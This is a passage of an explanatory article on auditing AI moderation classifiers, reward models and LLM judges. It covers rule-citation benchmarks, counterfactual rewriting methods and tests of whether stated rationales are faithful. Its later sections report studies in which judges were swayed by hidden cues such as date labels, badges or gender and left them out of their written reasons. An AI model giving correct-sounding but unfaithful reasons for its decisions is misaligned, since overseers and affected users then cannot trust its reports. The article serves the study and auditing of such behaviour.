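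Some labels look disputable. One text is an antisemitic joke that mentions a sex act. The reference labels are religion and gender, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 named religion and sexual content. The benchmark's definition of sexual content includes text that implies sexual acts, so there is a good case for the models' answer. Another text is an accusation that white Americans breed fighting dogs to pay for drugs. The labels are race and drug abuse, and three leading models named only race. The drug rule covers encouraging, glorifying or giving instructions for illegal drug use, which the text doesn't seem to do. If many labels are like these, some of the violations counted as missed aren't violations.

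Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1 helped label the data and are also among the top scorers. They may have benefited from agreeing with their own labels, although GLM-4.5 did just as well without labelling any of the data.

Turning on reasoning made the lists worse. DeepSeek-v3.1's micro-F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.68 and its coverage from 0.86 to 0.63, while GLM-4.5's micro-F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference on average across six models.

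### When the rules permit what a model usually flags

Task B has 2,000 texts, and the model judges each one under four sets of rules. Everything is allowed unless the active set forbids it.

| Rule set | Setting | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News livestream comments | Hate over nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination over socioeconomic class; all immoral behaviour |
| 2 | Esports live chat | Hate over sexual orientation or religion; insults over gender; discrimination over disability |
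| 3 | Shopping reviews | All insults; all immoral behaviour; hate over nationality or sexual orientation |
| 4 | Coding discussions | Prejudice over gender or nationality; insults over physical appearance; all hate |

Hateful remarks about a nationality are therefore forbidden in three of the settings and allowed in esports chat. The model doesn't have to name a rule, only to say whether the text breaks one. These are the F1 scores of six models:

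| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Grok-3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the highest averages of the models tested. Two worked examples in the prompt helped more here than on Task A, raising the average for these six models from 0.58 to 0.61. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55, so Dong and colleagues' advice to switch reasoning off seems too general.

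GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules, a weak point that the paper attributes to slang and permitted trash talk in esports chat. This explanation is doubtful, because the 2,000 texts are the same under every rule set. The number of texts that break a rule changes with the rules. General insults appear in 591 of the texts, and only the shopping rules forbid them all.

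That difference alone could produce the drop, even if the model's error rates stayed the same. Suppose a model flags 80% of forbidden texts and 20% of permitted ones, whatever the rules are. If 800 of the 2,000 texts are forbidden, it makes 640 correct flags and 240 wrong ones, a precision of 0.73. If only 400 are forbidden, it makes 320 of each, a precision of 0.50.

Even so, the models flagged many texts that the rules allowed. DeepSeek-v3.1's precision averaged 0.44 over the four rule sets, so on average more than half of its flags were on texts that broke no active rule. If the model cites an active rule for such a flag, the citation is wrong. The model may be applying a standard it learned in training, or it may be applying the active rules but misreading the text, for example by mistaking a permitted insult for forbidden hate. A few of the reference labels may also be wrong.

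In some cases, the model's explanation suggests that it recognised what was in the text and penalised it for something the rules didn't prohibit. GPT-4o mini flagged an insult aimed at a woman and wrote that the rules didn't permit insults, when they did. GPT-4o cleared the same text because insults were allowed. DeepSeek-R1 flagged a jibe about a millennial as age prejudice under the esports rules, which don't mention age.

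A more direct test is to delete the broken rule and check whether the model still flags the content. In *LPG* (2026), DynaGuard-8B, a model designed to apply custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of such cases. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests the same image under different policies.

A classifier that flags comments for permitted swearing alone may also be relying on the swearing when it correctly cites the nationality rule.

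### Exact match over several policies

Dong and colleagues left out OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b because they gave no usable answer on 58% and 92% of the Task A texts, respectively. OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard models by training these two further.

In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), which came out that October, the main test gives the model several policies at once. The model gets credit for a text only if its answers match the reference labels for every policy in the prompt. OpenAI calls the share of such texts multi-policy accuracy:

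| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

Despite these figures, gpt-oss-safeguard could still get most of its individual decisions right. If a prompt contained five policies and errors were independent, an accuracy of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each policy, or about 93% with ten policies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't do this conversion properly.

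The extra training given to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b improved multi-policy accuracy more than ordinary detection. The model beat gpt-oss-20b by 11.5 points on multi-policy accuracy, compared with 4.2 points in F1 score on a 2022 moderation dataset (82.9% versus 78.7%).

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes, so for its own Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to assess. It also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain made-up material that doesn't reflect the policy.

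### Rules with exceptions

A model can name a rule that fits the content and still be wrong to apply a penalty, because another rule makes an exception. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, test this with 2,166 pairs of images and text. They took public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, and divided them into 93 small rules of three types:

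- Content rules concern what is visible in the image or text, such as a graphic injury.
- Context rules concern the setting, such as whether the audience includes children.
- Justification rules concern the purpose, such as news reporting or raising awareness.

They also recorded 92 relations between rules. One rule may override another, determine whether another applies, or change how strict another is. Two rules can also be independent.

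In the benchmark's four tasks, a model identifies which rules a case meets, identifies the relations between rules, determines whether there is enough information to decide, and gives the outcome once the missing context is supplied. The last column below counts a case as correct only if the model gets the outcome right under every context supplied for it. The other columns are macro-F1 scores as percentages.

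| Model | Rules met | Relations | Enough information | Outcome | Every context right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4 |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 |
| Human experts, on a subset | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2 |

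LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for image safety, scored highest on content rules (83.7) but only 57.2 on context rules and 35.9 on justification rules. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8, 71.9 and 67.4 on the same three categories. If LLaVAGuard removes a news photo of an injury and cites the rule on graphic injuries, the citation fits the picture, but the model may have missed the exception for news. An auditor who checks only whether the cited rule matches the content would miss this mistake.

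Recognising that rules are independent matters for overdetermined penalties, where either of two violations would be enough. The three large commercial models scored only 49 to 53 on this, and four of the five open models scored 0. Giving models the rules already broken down didn't reliably help them judge whether they had enough information. The effect ranged from a loss of 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 to a gain of 5.5 points for InternVL3.5-8B.

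The reference labels could also contain mistakes that the models share. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 to find uncertain cases, and sent every disagreement to human experts. Where all four model judgments agreed, the experts checked only a random sample of 300 cases.

### Which scores are likely to have changed

The results from GMP and OpenAI are the most likely to be out of date, because they tested models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do better on both tests. GMP is public, so researchers can rerun it, but OpenAI's multi-policy test is internal.

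Later models' scores on other benchmarks suggest that naming the right rule is still hard. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in June on 1,000 conversations, each with three custom policies. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions. When the researchers also rewrote the policies using invented concepts, so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety, the figure fell to 12.9%.

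Exact match is a harsh measure for these policies, which average about 21 rules. A model that was right about each rule 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about 53% of the time. The fall from 54.0% to 12.9% is more informative than either figure alone because it shows how much GPT-5.5 depended on familiar rules and simple policies.

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) tested models against real decisions by Reddit moderators. Given a comment and its community's rules, the models had to identify which rule, if any, the comment broke. Half the comments broke no rule, so always answering "No rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored about 58%. It did best on widely shared rules such as civility (69%) and worst on rules that depend on the community, such as those against low-effort comments (43%).

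Part of the difficulty comes from allowing only one answer. In one example, a commenter calls a businessman a vulgar name and suggests that another user works for him. The moderator cited a rule against accusing people of being paid shills, while GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting others. GPT-5.2 got no credit, although the comment arguably breaks both rules.

Some developers now train small models to name broken rules. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to list every broken rule, giving full reward only for an exactly correct list and partial reward for one that overlapped with the correct list. Their 4-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether any rule was broken for 89.3% of items in their own test set, but only 71.8% in DynaBench, another test with custom policies. About half of DynaBench's items break no rule, so a model that never flagged anything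 would score about 51%. Zhang and colleagues also note that DynaBench's rules often resemble ordinary instructions, such as a ban on emojis. Both of AdaGuard's figures measure detection, so they don't show how often its list of broken rules was right.

A platform can get a more relevant figure from its own records. An auditor could take 100 recent penalties where the current model cited the nationality rule, hide the citation, and ask trained moderators to list every rule each comment breaks. If they include the nationality rule for 80 of the comments, the citation is right about 80% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The other rules they list show how often the model's citation was incomplete.

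## Testing by changing one feature or one rule

Moderators who review past citations can tell a platform how often its model names the right rule, but they can't tell it what caused a particular disputed penalty. To find that out, an auditor has to change either the output or the rules, keep the other fixed, and score the output again.

An auditor carries out the but-for and same-decision tests by editing the output, but these edits don't show which rule the classifier applied. Rule edits show which rule the flag depended on, but not which feature of the output triggered it. For example, deleting the nationality rule may remove the flag even if the classifier had misclassified the swearing as contempt.

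| Without the insult | Without the nationality rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flag disappears | Flag disappears | The classifier penalised the insult under the nationality rule |
| Flag disappears | Flag stays | It penalised the insult under another rule, or under a standard it learned in training |
| Flag stays | Flag disappears | It applied the nationality rule to something else in the comment |
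| Flag stays | Flag stays | Something else was enough for the flag, whether or not the insult also was |

If the two edits agree, they are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because each rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. The insult may still have led to the penalty only in combination with the swearing, so the auditor has to remove the swearing too.

Scores allow a finer check. Suppose removing the insult lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30 under the full rules, but only from 0.35 to 0.30 without the nationality rule. Nearly all of the insult's effect then depends on that rule. If the comment with the insult still scored 0.80 without the rule, most of the effect would not depend on it.

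Editing a rule works as a test only if the scorer takes its rules as input. Most reward models and traditional classifiers don't, so an auditor can test them only by editing the outputs they score.

### Removing a feature and putting it back

The simplest way to measure a feature's effect is to compare the average score of outputs that have it with the average of those that don't, but the difference also includes the effects of anything that tends to occur with the feature. It is better to have an LLM rewrite each output without the feature and compare the scores, though LLMs often make other changes too. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos even when told to change only one attribute.

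Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for these changes by rewriting twice. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. For an output that has the attribute, it works like this:

1. An LLM rewrites the output to remove the attribute.
2. The LLM rewrites that version to put the attribute back.
3. The scorer grades both rewrites.
4. The estimated effect is the score of the second rewrite minus the score of the first.

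In symbols, the effect for one output is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the output and R is the score. Re(y, 0) is a rewrite of y without the attribute, and Re(y, 1) is a rewrite with it.

Suppose a classifier scores an insulting comment 0.90, a rewrite without the insult 0.50, and a second rewrite that restores the insult 0.80. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the insult an effect of 0.40. But the original and the second rewrite both contain the insult, so the 0.10 difference must come from other changes, such as corrected typos. If both rewrites contain those changes, comparing the two rewrites cancels them out and gives an effect of 0.30.

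For an output without the feature, the LLM adds it first and then removes it. Reber and colleagues average the outputs that originally had the feature separately from those that didn't, because removing a feature and adding it can have different effects. The first average is usually the relevant one for a penalty.

These averages are provably unbiased under two assumptions. The LLM's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute or on the rest of the text. If either assumption fails, the averages may be biased.

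The second assumption fails for the forum comment if swearing and insults reinforce each other. The comment earlier scored 0.90 with both features, 0.45 with only the insult, 0.30 with only the swearing and 0.05 with neither. Suppose the LLM also removes the swearing whenever it rewrites. The first rewrite, which removes the insult, would score 0.05, and the second, which restores it, would score 0.45, so RATE would report an effect of 0.40. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give 0.85. The correct effect of the insult in the original comment, with the swearing kept, is 0.60. An auditor could at least notice the problem, because the restored version would score half as much as the original.

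When the second rewrite undoes a mistake in the first, the restored score doesn't show that anything went wrong. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o made a sentence about a criminal justice degree more negative by changing "able to" to "unable to". The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite reversed the change. The first edit had probably made the sentence false, so the drop may reflect accuracy more than sentiment.

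### How well the double rewrite works

The clearest test of RATE measured whether beginning a film review with a vowel changes its reward, which it should not. Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. The second began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect. Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the other two methods became more biased as typos increased.

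A second test measured whether review length affected a sentiment classifier, which it shouldn't. The researchers built 11 samples of about 9,000 reviews, with an increasingly strong link between length and positive sentiment. The effect estimated by simply comparing averages grew as the link strengthened. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

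A third test used 5,148 responses to measure the effect of helpfulness, which should raise the reward. The true effect was unknown, but it should have stayed the same as the researchers strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity. RATE's estimate stayed roughly constant, while the estimate from the simple comparison grew.

These results are good evidence that RATE avoids false findings, but weaker evidence that it measures real effects accurately, because the true effect was about zero in both tests where it was known.

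The correction also made a large difference on real reward models, where the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

### Changing one attribute in a comparison

A reward model's score is meaningful only relative to another response's score, so an auditor may want to know what would have made the losing response win. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, investigate this by editing responses one attribute at a time, using a list of 15 that includes harmlessness, correctness, neutrality and verbosity. They have an LLM pick out the words in the two responses that are relevant to the attribute, then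 edit around those words to make the winner worse or the loser better. They call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't.

Edits to the losing response are the useful ones for explaining a penalty. If that response wins once its tone is fixed, the tone was a but-for cause of the loss. Adding a fault to the winner shows that the model penalizes that fault, but not that the loser was penalized for it.

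An attribute can contribute to a penalty even if changing it produces only a semifactual, a changed response that gets the same outcome. If a response loses by 3 points and fixing its tone recovers 2.5, it still loses, although its tone accounts for most of the gap.

With GPT-4o as the editor, the method found at least one counterfactual for both responses in 69% of comparisons from a harmlessness dataset, 80% from a helpfulness dataset, and 33% from a third dataset with much longer responses. Two simpler ways of generating edits never exceeded 26%.

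The method can also show that two models score the same reply higher for different reasons. In one example, two reward models scored a reply that protected the privacy of a phone number's owner above one that tried to identify the owner. The first model's preference reversed after edits to any of five attributes, including appropriateness and assertiveness. The second model, whose training data included the harmlessness comparisons, reversed only after edits to sensitivity or informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis. The number of reversals depends partly on how far apart the two rewards were initially, so the size of each change is better evidence. On that measure, harmlessness was among the five most influential attributes for the second model but not for the first.

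He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use a stricter test. They add a feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and the feature passes only if both rewards move as expected. When GPT-4o picked attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list, only 19–23% passed, depending on the reward model. When GPT-4o described the features in its own words, 35–38% passed. Attributes such as "clarity" may fail partly because they are too broad to edit cleanly.

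Even a feature that passes can have very different effects when it is added and when it is removed. In one pair, the better reply explained that a MacBook has no legs, and the worse one said that it has four. Adding a clarification to the worse reply raised its reward by 5.6 points, while removing the clarification from the better reply lowered its reward by only 0.3. The addition may have corrected the false answer as well as clarifying it.

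Removing features also seems harder than adding them. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate edits out of 10 for how well they changed the feature and left the rest alone. Direct rewrites averaged 9.4 for additions and 8.0 for removals. The average for removals rose to 9.3 when an LLM first marked the words to change and dropped features that didn't clearly distinguish the two responses. GPT-5-mini was rating its own edits, but GPT-4.1-mini's ratings also showed an improvement.

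Some edits don't need an LLM. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test that changes only the final answer in a maths solution, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and checks that the reward moves accordingly. An auditor can similarly delete a swear word that only adds emphasis and leave every other word in place.

### Changing the rule

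An auditor can delete a rule, relax it or reverse its meaning. Reversal looks like the most demanding test, because a scorer that follows the rule should reach the opposite verdict.

The reversal test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to grade answers to medical conversations. Its verdicts changed as they should in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama.

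In most of the failures, the judge found a violation under both versions of the criterion. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. Some of these verdicts could be correct. If a criterion requires the correct dose and its reverse requires an incorrect one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but the published totals don't show how many pairs were strict opposites.

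The same judge was also poor at detecting changes in the answer. For each of 493 criteria, it was given one answer written to meet the criterion and another written to violate it. It got both right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8%, compared with 25% each for random guessing. An auditor can learn little from editing the rules of a judge this weak.

Negation could explain some of the failures. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of LLM judges on Korean customer-support dialogues, found that rewriting a requirement as a negation reduced agreement, much more with a Korean rubric than with an English one. In one case, the model correctly identified the relevant behaviour but applied the negated rule backwards. Relaxing a rule is therefore safer than reversing it by adding "not".

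Newer judges respond much better to changes in the rules. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five such judges strict and lenient versions of a safety policy and 200 records of AI agents at work. Switching to the lenient version changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, as they should have been.

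They also tested rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent. If the verdict changes between two equivalent wordings, one of the verdicts must be wrong, so this test needs no correct labels. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they reran the same prompt. Restructuring the policy's sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, the worst result. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the study, changed no more verdicts after rewording than after a rerun.

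The subtraction matters even at a temperature of 0. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each kind of equivalent rewording, compared with 6.8% when nothing was different.

Weng and colleagues found that the smallest effect of switching to the lenient policy was 32%, while the largest effect of an equivalent rewording was 10.4%. This suggests that judges react more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although they conclude that the reactions are comparable in strength. The difference could be smaller in an audit, because deleting one rule is a smaller change than relaxing a whole policy.

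The numbers on a grading scale can also affect the verdict. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbering of the levels but kept their definitions, then converted the scores back. They used agreement between two identical runs as a baseline and counted a drop of more than 0.02 as a violation. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement after reversal was no better than the baseline, and they concluded that no judge was fully immune.

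*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares how four factors affect a judge's strictness: the rubric's content, its presentation, the way the scores are combined, and the choice of model. The rubric's content had the largest effect, which suggests that judges don't generally ignore their rubrics.

### The same image under different policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* introduces a benchmark that keeps an image fixed and changes the policy. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity that a family policy blocks. The benchmark has 2,000 test items from 265 images and 28 policies. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and a program applied the policy to those facts to determine the correct answer. Any difference between the correct answers for the same image therefore comes from the policy.

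Dong and colleagues' moderation benchmark also changes the rules but scores each rule set separately. The Policy Shift Score instead uses pairs of prompts with the same image but different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
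| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

A model can have a decent F1 score without following the policy. If half the items are violations, blocking everything gives an F1 of about 67 and a Policy Shift Score of 0. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close to this on the first half of the benchmark, with an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0. Guessing independently under each policy would give a Policy Shift Score of about 25, so a much lower score suggests that the model usually gives the same answer under both policies.

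PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained on this kind of pair, scored 73.8 on policies from the same family as its training data and 70.4 on new ones. The smaller 3B version fell from 79.0 to 50.5. An auditor therefore can't assume a model that follows familiar policies will follow the platform's own.

Each benchmark prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, so the two prompts in a pair may differ in more than the decisive policy. In an audit, only the disputed rule should change.

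### Why an average doesn't settle one case

An average effect of 0.30 could mean that an insult adds 0.30 to every comment's score, or that it adds 0.60 to half the scores and nothing to the rest. A forum member whose comment was removed needs to know how much the insult added to that comment's score.

RATE's proof shows that, under the two assumptions, the expected difference between an output's two rewrites equals the effect for that output. An auditor could therefore rewrite the same comment many times and average the results. One double rewrite isn't enough, because the accidental changes in the two versions may not match. The assumptions are also harder to defend for one unusual comment than for the average over thousands.

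Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because they can share the same mistakes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and found that the majority verdict of 17 LLM judges was wrong 34% of the time. They estimated each verdict's risk of error from the judges' uncertainty, how well each judge's answer fitted the others', and whether the answers changed when the order or the rubric did. These estimates can help a platform choose which cases to send to a person, but 19.5% of the verdicts in the lower-risk half were still wrong.

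Some features can't be removed without changing the meaning. Reber and colleagues found that neutral text has no sentiment to reverse, so an attempt to reverse it in a question about folding clothes changed "perfectly square" to "frustratingly square". On the forum, a slur may be both the swearing and the insult. A polite sentence expressing the same contempt might separate them, but it may also be a milder insult. If the people checking the edits can't agree on an equivalent, the auditor can still test the rule but can't say what the swearing contributed to the penalty.

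### A protocol for one disputed output

These steps are for the forum comment, with a classifier that reads its rules:

1. Record the model version, prompt, settings and threshold, and rerun the original comment 20 times to see how much the score varies by itself.
2. Take ten other comments that clearly break the nationality rule and no other. Replace the rule with a statement that the forum allows such remarks. If the classifier still flags most of them, it isn't relying on the written rule, and the auditor shouldn't attribute the penalty to it.
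3. Write five harmless rewordings of the disputed comment that keep the swearing and the insult. The spread of their scores is the noise that editing adds.
4. Write five versions without the swearing, five with a neutral remark in place of the insult, and five with both changes. Several people or models should work independently, so that they don't all make the same mistake.
5. Put the removed features back into each version, as in RATE. If the restored versions don't score like the harmless rewordings, the edits probably changed something else.
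6. Have people who haven't seen the scores check every edit, and discard any that changed more than they should have.
7. Score the versions from steps 3 and 4 under the current rules, under an equivalent rewording of them, and with the nationality rule replaced as in step 2.

Replacing the rule with an explicit permission is better than deleting it, because a classifier with no instruction on insults may rely on what it learned in training. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning shows how much the result could change from a change in wording alone.

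Five versions are enough to detect a large effect. If an edit made no difference, the chance that all five edited versions would score below all five harmless rewordings is 1 in 252. With three of each, it is 1 in 20. This assumes the edits are independent, and five rewrites from the same model may not be.

With a threshold of 0.40, the results might look like this:

| Version | Current rules | Nationality insults allowed |
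|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewordings | 0.84–0.93, five flags | 0.27–0.36, no flags |
| No swearing | 0.43–0.52, five flags | 0.05–0.11, no flags |
| Neutral remark instead of insult | 0.25–0.35, no flags | 0.24–0.34, no flags |
| Both changes | 0.04–0.10, no flags | 0.04–0.09, no flags |

The insult triggered the flag under the nationality rule. The swearing raises the score a lot, which is a fault in the classifier, but the comment would have been flagged without it.

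For a reward model, the auditor has to leave out the rule edits and use a competing response's score as the threshold. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a similar calculation for harmless edits. The method neutralises surface features of the preferred response, such as formatting or tone, and records how much that response's lead changes and whether it still wins. When no valid edit is available, the method sets the sensitivity to 0. In an audit, "not tested" would be the right entry, since a zero would look like evidence that the feature had no effect.

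The auditor should decide what counts as a finding before seeing any scores. A reasonable rule is to report that a feature was necessary for the penalty only if all of these conditions hold:

- All the harmless rewordings get the penalty, and none of the versions without the feature do.
- Restoring the feature restores the penalty.
- Rewording the rules without changing their meaning leaves the decisions the same.

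The auditor should report that a feature was unnecessary only if every version without it still gets the penalty and the last condition also holds. If the results meet neither standard, the auditor can write more versions, up to a limit set in advance, and report no finding if the results still meet neither.

The auditor may have a finding about one feature and not another. Suppose two of the five versions without swearing had scored 0.37 and the other three had scored above 0.43. The insult would still be necessary for the flag, but the auditor couldn't say whether the insult was enough without the swearing. "No finding" would mean that the test was inconclusive, not that the swearing made no difference.

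## Testing the reason that the scorer gives

Many LLM judges and some moderation classifiers return a written reason, or rationale, with the score. Suppose the forum removes the comment that swears and insults a nationality, and the classifier's rationale is that it "demeans people for their nationality". This rationale doesn't show that the insult caused the removal, even though it sounds right.

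A reason is correct if the output has the feature it names and the rules forbid that feature. It is faithful if that feature produced the score, and persuasive if readers accept it. The forum's rationale is correct regardless of what produced the score, because the comment contains the insult and the rules forbid insults. If only the swearing produced the score, though, the rationale is unfaithful. A rationale that named the swearing would be faithful but incorrect, because the rules allow swearing. Members would probably find it less persuasive, but the developers would learn more from it.

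A language model can easily give a correct but unfaithful reason, because it only has to find something in the comment that fits a rule, which doesn't require knowing how the score was produced. A reason written after the score can't have influenced the score. When the model writes the reason first, the score may depend on it, but the swearing could still affect both.

A reader can't tell whether a scorer's stated reason is faithful from how plausible it sounds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 argument that assessing faithfulness requires counterfactual tests, and adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

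### Influences that rationales leave out

Earlier studies found this problem in chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them, as *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) recounts. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that newer reasoning models also left out hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

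LLM judges do the same. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose between two responses, with made-up labels dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and none of its rationales mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, and its rationales didn't mention dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned dates in 57% of its rationales on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. These are older models and each test used only 100 pairs, but the larger shifts are unlikely to be due to chance.

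*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general measure, the correlation between each feature's estimated effect on a model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention that feature. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman in 70% of runs, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

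The correlation can mislead when there are few features. Removing the insult from the forum comment lowers its score by 0.60, and removing the swearing lowers it by 0.45. If every rationale mentions the insult and none mentions the swearing, the correlation is 1, even though the rationales leave out a large influence. Matton and colleagues pool many questions to get more reliable estimates. For a single penalty, looking at the effects and mentions directly is better.

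### Keeping the text fixed and changing the labels

Tapwal and colleagues, whose study came out in May, measured shifts in both verdicts and rationales. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- **Hidden:** no labels.
- **True:** labels that attribute one summary to an LLM and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences.
- **Inverted:** the same labels, swapped.
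- **Placebo:** a credible badge that carries no information.
- **Late reveal:** inverted labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to change the verdict.

Most of the tests used two paraphrased summaries from the same LLM, so that a difference in quality couldn't explain a preference. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Because both summaries came from the same LLM, even the "true" labels were accurate for only one of them.

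The verdict measure is how much more often the judge picks the summary that the label favours:

$$\text{shift} = \max\big(0,\ p_{\text{label}} - p_{\text{hidden}}\big)$$

Here p is the share of verdicts for that summary. The table gives the results when the judges stated a verdict and then explained it. The first three columns of figures show how often they chose the summary labelled as an LLM's, or the one in the same position when that label was absent.

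| Judge | Hidden | True | Placebo | Changed verdict after late reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 68% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 23% | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 92% | 82% |

The judges never called a tie, and the labels affected every judge's verdicts. The placebo badge had nearly as strong an effect on some judges, though it shifted Qwen's verdicts in the opposite direction. The paper's text and tables contradict each other about the inverted labels, so it is safer to ignore that condition. It is also safer to treat the late-reveal figures with some caution, because that condition begins with the same inverted labels.

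For the rationales, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at pairs where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{label}}, e_{\text{hidden}})}{2}$$

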